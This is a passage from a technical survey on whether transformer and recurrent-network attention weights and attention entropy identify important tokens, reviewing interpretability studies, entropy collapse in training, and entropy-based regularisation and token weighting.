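These measures also stop at or before the end of the layer. Value zeroing includes the feed-forward network, which may amplify a small difference or remove a large one, but the other measures leave it out. No single-layer score measures whether later layers use what a token added.

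ALTI and the value zeroing tests use attention rollout to extend their scores to the whole model. Rollout multiplies the score matrices from successive layers. Suppose position P gets half its layer-2 vector from position Q, and Q's vector is 60% its own token and 40% a token R. Rollout gives R a share of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in P through this path. That figure is correct only if layer 2 passes on Q's mixture in the same proportions. If layer 2's value matrix keeps only the part that came from R, R's true share is 0.5 and the token at Q contributes nothing.

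## Do attention weights and entropy identify important tokens?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights identify the tokens a prediction depends on. This question is about the whole model, while the measures so far describe a single head or layer. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different interventions to test it.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

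*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for treating attention weights as an explanation: the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, this is

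$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector. The model has one row of attention weights for the whole text. It has no separate value vectors, so the $h_t$ take their place.

To test the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures. One is how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted from the input. The other is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives averages over texts, with a range where the figure differs between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

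| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, deletion | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

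A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In a BiLSTM, the vector at one word's position can contain information from every other word. The much higher figures in the last column suggest that this mixing largely explains the weak agreement.

Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and how they rank in importance is mostly noise. This could lower τ even if the measures agreed about the top few words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the deletion and gradient rankings, which are subject to the same noise, generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although they accepted that agreement might still be strong among the top words.

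### Permuted and adversarial weights

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small even when one word had a large weight. In one film review, the model's attention was on "waste", and it gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006.

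They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, the alternative weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same score.

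Texts that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these texts reliably indicate the disease.

### Why alternative weights are easy to find

The formula for the prediction accounts for both the general result and the exception. If we write $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, each word has a single score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average

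$$\sum_t a_t z_t.$$

A change to the weights preserves the prediction if it preserves this average and the sum of the weights. These two conditions leave at least $n-2$ independent directions in which the weights of an $n$-word text can change. A text therefore needs only three words for its weights to change without affecting the prediction, whatever the dimension of the vectors.

If a model gives four words weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and their scores are −6, −5, −5 and −4, the weighted average is −5.96 and the prediction is 0.003. Moving all the weight to the second word changes the prediction to 0.007, which is within the permitted change of 0.01. If the scores are instead −6, 0, 1 and 1, the original prediction is still 0.003, but the same move raises it to 0.5. The more positions lead to the same answer, the more alternative weightings leave the prediction nearly unchanged.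 A BiLSTM tends to produce the first situation because it copies information about the whole text into many positions, while the diabetes notes resemble the second.

The first case also shows how limited the adversarial test is. Removing the first word from the attention and rescaling the other weights changes the prediction only from 0.003 to 0.009, but setting that word's vector to zero while keeping the weights changes it to 0.47. The adversarial result therefore shows that the prediction doesn't require those particular weights, not that the highlighted word contributed little to it.

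### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. In a working model, one set of parameters must produce the weights for every text. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

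A stricter test is to train a second complete model to match the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The results depend on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, the second model closely matched the first on business and world news, but not on the baseball and hockey posts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but training failed to produce attention that differed from the original.

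Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights for individual texts on the same kinds of task, so the extra constraint seems to come from using one set of parameters for all texts. That would make sense for question answering, where the relevant passage is in a different place in each text. But a failed training run doesn't prove that no alternative model exists.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that replacing the learned weights with equal ones made little difference to the predictions on some tasks. A task that a model can solve without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes instead that equal weights work because the effective part of attention is already fairly even. However, the projection itself could produce this evenness.

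### Removing the tokens with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They ignored the mixing before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, which is the same as removing those tokens' keys. The rescaling kept the weighted average of the vectors from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

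Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of text classifiers with five or ten classes. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences. Removing the item with the most weight usually changed the prediction more than removing a random item. Where it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. This supports the weak claim that a much larger weight usually goes with a larger effect.

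The size of the effect was less predictable. Even when the top item had 0.4 more weight than the random one, their effects were often nearly equal. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, kept the same predicted class after either removal. Many documents contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the class, so removing one may not change the prediction. Removing a key with a large weight can also have little effect when the removed vector is close to the average.

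Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how much the probability of the predicted class responds to a change in each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

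The gradient has an advantage because it depends on the attended vectors. If $g$ is the direction in which the attention output most increases the probability of the predicted class, the gradient for token $j$ is proportional to $g \cdot v_j$. Multiplying by the attention weight gives $a_j (g \cdot v_j)$, which Serrano and Smith also tested. This product often required slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. It has the same form as a contribution weight, except that it measures each token's vector along $g$ instead of along the output.

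The four-token head shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the second component of the head output exceeds 0.02. The original output is (0.35, 0.05), so the answer is "yes". The gradient ranking puts C first, so the answer changes after one removal. The attention ranking puts S, B and A before C. Removing each of them increases C's share of the remaining weight, so the answer doesn't change until C is removed.

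The results also depended on how much the models mixed information between words before the attention layer. Among models that attended to words, those that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decisions after far fewer removals than the recurrent models did. In models with no mixing, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. These models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, so mixing improves the predictions but makes attention harder to interpret.

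### What carries over to transformers

Most of the models in this dispute were recurrent networks with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. But the same algebra applies to a transformer head, because it also takes a weighted average. Different weights can give the same output, and removing a key has little effect when its value vector resembles that output.

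Positions in a deep layer of a transformer hold information from many tokens, so a ranking of positions isn't a ranking of input words. In models such as BERT, the vector at most positions still identifies the input word, but a head doesn't necessarily use the part of the vector that does so.

In a transformer, unlike in a BiLSTM, attention is the only way information moves between positions. A BiLSTM moves information between words before its attention layer, which is why scrambling the attention weights often has little effect on its predictions. If every head in every layer of a transformer gives a token zero weight, that token can't affect the prediction at any other position. Geva and colleagues showed how much a prediction can depend on attention by blocking attention to a prompt's subject.

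A single attention weight may matter less in a transformer than in the 2019 models, whose attention output went almost straight to the classifier. A transformer head adds its output to those of many other heads, and the same information may arrive by another path. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence against interpreting one row of weights as an explanation, but weak evidence about how much a transformer depends on attention overall.

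### Weights that carry the answer

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that attention weights can also mislead by carrying information themselves, although we usually assume that they only select information from the attended vectors. For example, a model could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The next part of the model would then only need to detect which position the model attended to.

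To show that this happens, they trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews. They restricted attention to each review's first five tokens and four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same in every review, but computed the query from the whole review. The table shows the percentage of attention on the extra tokens, averaged over ten training runs. The models differ in how they process the weighted vectors after attention.

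| Processing after attention | Review | On A | On B, C and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Neural network | Positive | 16.1 | 0.9 | 17.0 |
| Neural network | Negative | 1.3 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

Equal weights would put 44% on the extra tokens. The model that summed the vectors put more than that on them for both classes, and its choice of token was almost enough to tell whether a review was positive or negative. Since the extra tokens are identical in every review, the choice had to depend on the query, which already contained information from the text. Bai and colleagues note that "A" happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad" in the word vectors they used, which may be why the model used it for positive reviews.

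The extra tokens may well be important if importance is measured by intervening on this model. If "A" signals a positive review, setting its vector to zero could remove the signal. But a reader can't learn from "A" which words made the review positive. The experiment supports the claim that attention can encode a label, but it doesn't show how often this happens when attention is unrestricted.

Something similar could happen in a transformer with attention sinks. The weight on a sink determines how much a head adds from the other tokens, and the model computes that weight from a query that may already summarise the text. The weight could then carry information even though the sink's value vector is the same in every text.

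Bai and colleagues also tested two remedies. One trains the rest of the model with random attention weights, freezes it, and only then trains the attention layer. The rest of the model never sees weights that depend on the label, so it can't learn to decode them. The other gives each training example with label $y$ and attention weights $m$ an importance of

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)},$$

which reduces the influence of examples whose label is easy to guess from the attention weights alone. With these remedies, the extra tokens received between 3% and 21% of the attention. This was a reduction in every case but one. For positive reviews in the model with a neural network after attention, reweighting raised the figure slightly, from 17.0% to 20.5%.

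They then trained attention to explain a separate model by selecting 10 words from each IMDB review. The score measures how often the separate model gave the same answer from those words as from the whole review. When the selector also received the model's original answer, ordinary training scored 48.8%, random pretraining 97.1% and reweighting 94.3%. But on images of the digits 3 and 8, random pretraining lowered the score from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%.

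This intervention keeps the selected words and discards the rest, so it tests whether those words are enough to produce the model's answer, not whether the model relied on them. A mixed review may contain ten words that produce a positive answer and ten others that produce a negative one. A selector with access to the model's answer can choose whichever set produces that answer.

### Does concentrated attention identify tokens better?

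Jain and Wallace tested whether a concentrated row is a better guide than a diffuse one, since it seems to leave less room for another explanation. They found only a weak trend for adversarial weights to be harder to find in texts with a large maximum weight. All their datasets included texts with a very concentrated row and a very different alternative that gave nearly the same prediction. The earlier example with a weight of 0.97 is such a case, since low entropy doesn't prevent other positions from having similar scores.

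In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied attention that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, using three text classification tasks. With or without this sparsity, they found only a weak relation between an input word and the internal vector at the same position. They found no other way to use the sparse weights to identify a small set of influential words, and concluded that sparsity might even make attention less useful for understanding a model.

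This can happen because the vector at one position can mix information from many words. If a head gives all its weight to one position, its entropy is zero. But if the vector at that position depends equally on 20 words, the head's output depends on all 20. Attention entropy reflects how many positions a head draws on, which can be far fewer than the number of words that influence its output.

A concentrated head may also have the same attention pattern in every text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid and colleagues (2022) replaced the input-dependent attention matrices of pretrained transformers with constant ones, made by averaging each head's weights over many inputs. Replacing all the matrices lowered performance on six tasks by an average of 8% relative to the models' baseline, while replacing half made little or no difference. Performance fell more in models that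 had performed better to begin with.

Replacing a head's attention weights with a constant matrix stops them from varying with the text but keeps general patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to a sink. The results support the claim that these tasks need much less text-dependent attention than the models use. They don't show that the models can do without attention, because the constant matrices still move information between positions. A constant matrix should do badly when the relevant token can be anywhere, as when a model has to find a passkey in a long text.

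Entropy can help show whether a head's attention pattern is fixed or depends on the text. The test compares the entropy of the head's average row at a given position across texts with the average entropy of the individual rows. These values differ only if the rows differ. For a head that always attends to the previous token, both are zero. A head that focuses on one different position in each text has a low average entropy, but its averaged row has a high entropy. The difference measures how much substituting a constant matrix would change the attention pattern, but not how much it would worsen the prediction.

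### Concentrated heads and important heads

Attention concentration can also be compared with the importance of heads rather than tokens. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) did this for translation models, calling a head confident if its largest weight, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence marker, was high on average. Most confident heads were also important according to a separate estimate of each head's contribution to the prediction. When they trained an English-to-Russian model to switch off as many heads as possible, it lost 38 of its 48 encoder heads, but its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points.

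This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that disabling a few high-entropy heads did the most damage to a language model. Leaving the end-of-sentence marker out of the confidence measure may explain part of the difference, because heads that attend mainly to that marker then don't count as confident. The first layer may explain more of it, since Voita and colleagues' clearest exception was a first-layer head that was important but not confident, and three of Chen and colleagues' four high-entropy heads were also in the first layer.

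Gupta and colleagues compared entropy with two interventions, ablation and activation patching, in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer for tabular data. The part they studied has 18 layers with three heads each. Ablation disables a head and measures the change in the prediction, to test whether the prediction depends on that head. Activation patching runs the model on a corrupted input, inserts the head's output from a clean run, and measures how far the prediction recovers, to test whether that output is enough to restore it.

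In the first of two artificial tasks, the model predicts $ab + c$ from three numbers. In the second, it predicts the square of the sum of 50 numbers. The table gives each head's lowest normalised entropy and largest ablation effect, in standard deviations, with the layer (numbered from 0) in brackets.

| Head | Lowest entropy, first task | Largest ablation effect, first task | Lowest entropy, second task | Largest ablation effect, second task |
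|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 (0) | 0.015 (13) | 0.22 (0) | 0.023 (15) |
| 1 | 0.61 (0) | 0.016 (12) | 0.63 (6) | 0.035 (17) |
| 2 | 0.21 (6) | 0.076 (0) | 0.21 (6) | 0.074 (16) |

Head 2 has the lowest entropy and the largest ablation effect on both tasks. But head 0's attention is almost as concentrated, and disabling head 0 had little effect. In all six cases, a head's entropy was lowest in a different layer from the one where disabling it did the most damage.

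The patching results differ again. On the first task, patching head 2 restored the prediction most at layer 6, where the head's entropy was also lowest. Gupta and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the layer is active. However, patching head 1 at layer 12 restored nearly as much (0.196 standard deviations, compared with 0.228 for head 2), although head 1's reported entropy never fell below 0.61. On the second task, patching head 2 had its largest effect at layer 13, where it moved the prediction further from the clean one. The head's entropy was 0.31 there, compared with 0.21 at layer 6.

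Gupta and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their results are better evidence that it is not sufficient than that it is necessary. Head 1's attention was never concentrated, yet its largest ablation effect on the second task was bigger than that of head 0, whose attention was much more concentrated. They use entropy as one of several signals and don't identify important layers with it alone, which is sensible given these figures. The evidence comes from three heads per layer and two artificial tasks, so it can show that the measures may disagree but not how often.

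### Attention changes during fine-tuning

Attention patterns can also change in unimportant ways. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much the rows of attention weights in each layer changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each row before and after fine-tuning.

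They compared these changes with importance scores from edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of another. The method estimates how much the model's confidence in the right answer would change if the edge carried its signal from a corrupted input:

$$S_{u \to v} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{v}\mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta a_v\right]\big|.$$

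Here $\Delta a_v$ is the change in the signal arriving at component $v$, and $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the confidence measure with respect to that signal. Because this is an approximation, Li, Sen and colleagues checked it with real patching. Corrupting the 400 top-ranked edges cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

The layers whose attention changed most weren't necessarily those with the highest importance scores, and the changes were spread over more layers than the scores were. The paper measures this spread by dividing each layer's value by the total over all layers and computing a normalised entropy. The entropy was between 0.40 and 0.74 for the importance scores and consistently higher for the attention changes. Because it is computed over layers rather than tokens, it doesn't measure how concentrated any head's attention is.

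Part of this difference comes from the method. The importance scores include only the top 400 edges, while the attention changes include every head. Keeping only the largest values tends to make a distribution more concentrated. The scores also cover feed-forward networks, whose importance needn't show up in attention. And they measure how much the fine-tuned model relies on a component, even though that component may have already been important before fine-tuning and hardly changed.

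The result is still a reason not to treat a large change in attention as evidence that a head has learned the task. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average divergence per layer was roughly 7 to 10. If a row had nearly all its weight on one token before fine-tuning and only 0.001 on it afterward, the divergence would be about 6.9 with natural logarithms. Moving a sink from one token to another could therefore produce a divergence this large while barely changing the head's output. The study didn't test this explanation, but comparing the head outputs before and after fine-tuning would.

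### Learning which heads to trust

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from methods that learn how to use it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), predicts how removing parts of a source text would change the probability of a model's response. It treats the attention weights of the different heads as features and learns a coefficient for each head. The score of a source $k$, such as a sentence, has the form

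$$\mathrm{score}_k = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{a}_{h,k},$$

where $\bar{a}_{h,k}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives the source while the model writes its response, and $\theta_h$ is the learned coefficient. The training data come from actually removing sources and recording what happens.

Suppose one head retrieves facts and gives 0.30 of its weight to sentence X and 0.05 to sentence Y. Another head mostly attends to punctuation and gives X 0.10 and Y 0.60. A plain average ranks Y first, with 0.325 compared with 0.20 for X. If experiments show that only the first head's attention predicts the effect of removing a sentence, the heads' coefficients might be 1 and 0.1. The weighted scores are then 0.31 for X and 0.11 for Y.

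The learned scores were nearly as accurate as repeated removal and took much less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used them to discard unimportant parts of the context in question answering, which improved the answers. These results support the claim that attention weights contain information about what a response depends on.

It doesn't contradict the negative results of 2019, which concern a single row of unmodified weights, mostly in recurrent networks. Here a fitted model combines the weights from every head of a transformer, and removal experiments determine how much each head counts. The sources are also longer than single words. Tokens often mix information within a sentence, so adding up the attention to all its tokens should lose less information than ranking them separately. Contribution weights, which take the value vectors into account, also predicted the effects of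 removal better than raw attention in most of Cunningham and Cirone's tests.

A learned coefficient describes a head's average behaviour, so it can't adjust when a head that usually retrieves facts acts as a sink in a particular text. Redundancy is harder to handle because removing either of two sentences that state the same fact may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. Adding separate scores for the two sentences gives the same total effect whether they repeat each other or supply different facts, unless the attention weights differ.

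## Entropy as a signal in training and inference

Attention entropy can be useful even if it doesn't identify the tokens a prediction depends on. Researchers use it to monitor training, change what a model learns, save memory and computation, and detect wrong answers. Entropy can help detect errors just by correlating with them, but raising it during training helps only if the change itself, or something that comes with it, improves the model.

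### Entropy collapse

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy during training, averaged over tokens, heads and examples. In a vision transformer, the loss began to oscillate just as entropy dipped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to almost zero and training diverged (the loss grew out of control). They call this pathologically low entropy "entropy collapse", and they also found it alongside unstable training in translation and speech recognition.

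One experiment tested whether low attention entropy causes unstable training by cutting the softmax temperature to a tenth partway through training, which multiplies every logit by ten. When the cut came at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value, entropy in the first block dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When it came at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the cut. Only the early cut pushed the curvature of the loss past the point where training steps overshoot.

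This experiment changes entropy directly, but it also changes how strongly the weights respond to the logits. If we multiply the logits by $\beta$, then

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = \beta\, a_j (1 - a_j).$$

With $\beta = 10$, this derivative is 2.5 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.01 for a weight of 0.999. Rows where two tokens nearly tie become ten times as sensitive, while rows that have already collapsed hardly respond. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) likewise argues that a sharper softmax makes training harder because tiny differences between logits can cause large changes in the weights. The instability could therefore come from near-ties rather than from low entropy itself.

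### A lower bound on entropy

Larger logits lower entropy, and logits grow with the query and key matrices. Zhai and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let $X$ contain the vectors of the $n$ tokens, and let $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ be the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. Define

$$\sigma = \lVert W_K W_Q^\top \rVert_2 \, \lVert X X^\top \rVert_2, \qquad \Delta = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}.$$

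Every row's entropy then satisfies

$$H_i \ge \ln\!\big(1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}\big) + \frac{\Delta (n-1) e^{-\Delta}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of a row whose logits are all equal except one, which is larger by $\Delta$. A row of logits has norm at most $\sigma$, and this pattern has the lowest entropy for a given norm.

The bound falls quickly as $\sigma$ grows. For 1,000 tokens, the smallest possible effective number is about 600 at $\sigma = 5$, 1.6 at $\sigma = 10$, and 1.005 at $\sigma = 15$. Modest growth in the weights can therefore make collapse possible.

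For typical models, though, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Layer normalisation gives a 768-component token vector a squared length of about 768, before any learned scaling, so $\lVert XX^\top \rVert_2$ is at least 768. If $\lVert W_K W_Q^\top \rVert_2$ is 1, then $\sigma$ is at least 96 even after dividing the logits by $\sqrt{64}$, and the bound is practically zero. Most heads in such a model could still have high entropy. The theorem shows how growing weights permit collapse, but we can't use it to predict when collapse happens.

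### Controlling the size of the weights

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert W \rVert_2} W,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has a spectral norm of $|\gamma|$. Since $\gamma$ can take any value, the model can still represent the same functions, but it learns the size of each matrix separately from its direction.

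This matters because common optimisers such as Adam change every entry of a matrix by a similar amount, so the spectral norm of an update tends to grow with the matrix's width. The size of an update to the single number $\gamma$ doesn't depend on the width.

On ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. The standard vision transformer diverged in seven of them. With σReparam and without the usual layer normalisation, all eight runs converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. Fixing the spectral norm without a learned $\gamma$ also kept training stable, but that model reached only 69.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best σReparam model of the same size, evidently because its weights had too little freedom to grow.

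The next table shows how many of three translation runs diverged or failed to train. Post-LN models normalise after each block, and DeepNorm also rescales the residual connections.

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The added stability came with lower BLEU scores. With 50 layers, where DeepNorm was already stable, adding σReparam lowered its score from 29.2 to 28.3. With 100 layers, all three runs with σReparam succeeded but averaged 28.0, while the one successful run without it scored 29.2.

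In these results, σReparam often prevents both entropy collapse and divergence. But it rescales every linear layer, including those in the feed-forward networks, so it may prevent divergence in some way other than by keeping entropy up. Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

### Large logits, low precision and other failures

Later work often tries to control the logits. *MERIT* (2025) reports that training GPT models in large batches with AdamW, a variant of Adam, makes the largest logits rise sharply until a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) slows logit growth by changing the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper layers. This delays collapse, because a head can concentrate its weight on one token only if its logits are far enough apart.

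Large logits don't necessarily make training fail. In *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025), the logits of heads with 64-component keys grew more on longer texts. With BF16, a 16-bit number format, training was stable on texts of 512 tokens but diverged on texts of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, training was much more stable, even when the logits exploded. This suggests that low entropy isn't enough to cause divergence, because if it were, the number format should matter less. The evidence is indirect because large logits that are nearly equal still give high entropy.

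Replacing softmax can also prevent divergence. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) compares two models for single-cell biology, each with 160 million parameters, that differ only in their attention. One uses softmax, and the other applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, so its weights need not sum to one. Both were trained on inputs of 8,000 tokens without gradient clipping, which normally limits the size of training steps. The softmax model diverged after 55,600 steps, while the sigmoid model completed all 80,000. This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show how often softmax fails under ordinary settings.

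Another approach is to limit the logits directly. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a large language model, clips its queries and keys for this purpose. According to *Force without transmission* (2026), normalising queries and keys prevents entropy collapse. That paper studies rank collapse, a different failure in which all tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Its models suffered harmful rank collapse without entropy collapse, so healthy attention entropy doesn't guarantee that training is going well.

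*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates which initial weights lead to each kind of collapse. Models that start in either condition fail to train, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the initial scale of the weights affects whether a model trains, although the scale affects other things besides entropy.

Low entropy in some layers can also be harmless. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a change to attention that improved performance without changing the low entropy of some layers. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training naturally drives softmax towards concentrated weights, and cites work that treats such patterns as useful. A sudden fall in entropy is therefore a stronger warning sign than a low value.

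None of this work identifies important tokens, because it uses entropy only to describe the state of a layer.

### Raising entropy to reduce bias

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, made high entropy part of the training goal. Hate-speech classifiers often learn to treat identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of hate, so they misclassify harmless sentences. The usual remedies need a list of such terms. Attanasio and colleagues instead encouraged every token to draw on more of its sentence, by fine-tuning BERT with the loss

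$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_\ell H^\ell.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $H^\ell$ is the average attention entropy in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term.

The bias test uses artificial sentences that place each identity term in both hateful and harmless contexts. The table gives the AUC, calculated separately on each term's sentences and then averaged over terms. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. SOC is an earlier method that reduces the importance of listed terms.

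| Dataset | BERT | BERT with SOC | BERT with the entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Several kinds of hate speech, English | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.3 |

The entropy term helped on both English datasets. On the Italian dataset, every version scored below chance, so the small gain is weak evidence of reduced bias. SOC also did slightly better on two other bias measures for English misogyny (76.6 compared with 75.2), though its results varied more between runs.

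Performance on ordinary test data also improved. On the third dataset, the F1 score, weighted by class size, rose from 64.7 to 83.1. But 88% of that test set is hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would score about 82.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the training changed the outcome, but it is less clear that spreading attention produced the gain. Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over heads and then apply softmax a second time before computing entropy. The averaged weights all lie between 0 and 1, so the second softmax makes them nearly equal. In a tweet of 30 tokens, a row with all its weight on one token gets an entropy of 3.37 nats, barely below the maximum of 3.40. Heads that each concentrate on a different token can also satisfy the new term, because their average is spread out.

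Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to find the words on which an ordinary classifier relies too heavily. They averaged each word's entropy over the training data and listed the words with the lowest averages. For English misogyny, the list included "girls", "shut" and "stupid". But with the formula as written, a tweet's length affects the result more than its attention does. The maximum entropy for a 20-token tweet is 3.00 nats, while a fully concentrated row in a 30-token tweet has 3.37. Words that mostly occur in short tweets would therefore appear on the list whatever the model's attention. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the tweet's length, or checking how the prediction changes when each word is removed, would make the list more reliable.

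### Choosing which tokens to train on

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and a program checks the final result. Each answer gets a single reward, and training normally applies it equally to every token. Li and colleagues used attention entropy to test whether some tokens provide a better training signal than others. They ranked the tokens in each answer by normalised entropy and trained Qwen3-8B on only the lowest or highest fifth.

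They also tried a gentler method that keeps every token but changes its influence:

$$w_t = (1 - \bar{\alpha}_t)\, w_{\text{low}} + \bar{\alpha}_t\, w_{\text{high}}.$$

The score $\bar{\alpha}_t$ runs from 0 for the token with the lowest entropy in the batch to 1 for the highest. Over the first 80 training steps, $w_{\text{low}}$ falls from 1 to 0 and $w_{\text{high}}$ rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis shifts from tokens with concentrated attention to tokens with diffuse attention. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and average accuracy over four benchmarks, including AIME.

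| Tokens used for training | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 5.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| 20% with the lowest attention entropy | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| 20% with the highest attention entropy | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| 20% with the most uncertain next-token prediction | 1.8 | 34.4 |
| All, reweighted by entropy in layer 20 | 9.8 | 37.2 |

On average, neither extreme did as well as a random fifth. Training on the high-entropy tokens alone collapsed in five of eight runs, often into very short answers. The other three runs averaged 35.8 and reached 12.3 on AIME, but counting only the successful runs makes this method look better than it is.

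Reweighting all the tokens worked better. Each of its three runs had a higher average than any of the three baseline runs. The average rounded to 37.4 whether the entropy came from layer 8 or layer 31. Reweighting also raised the average from 37.5 to 41.1 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 30.8 to 34.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

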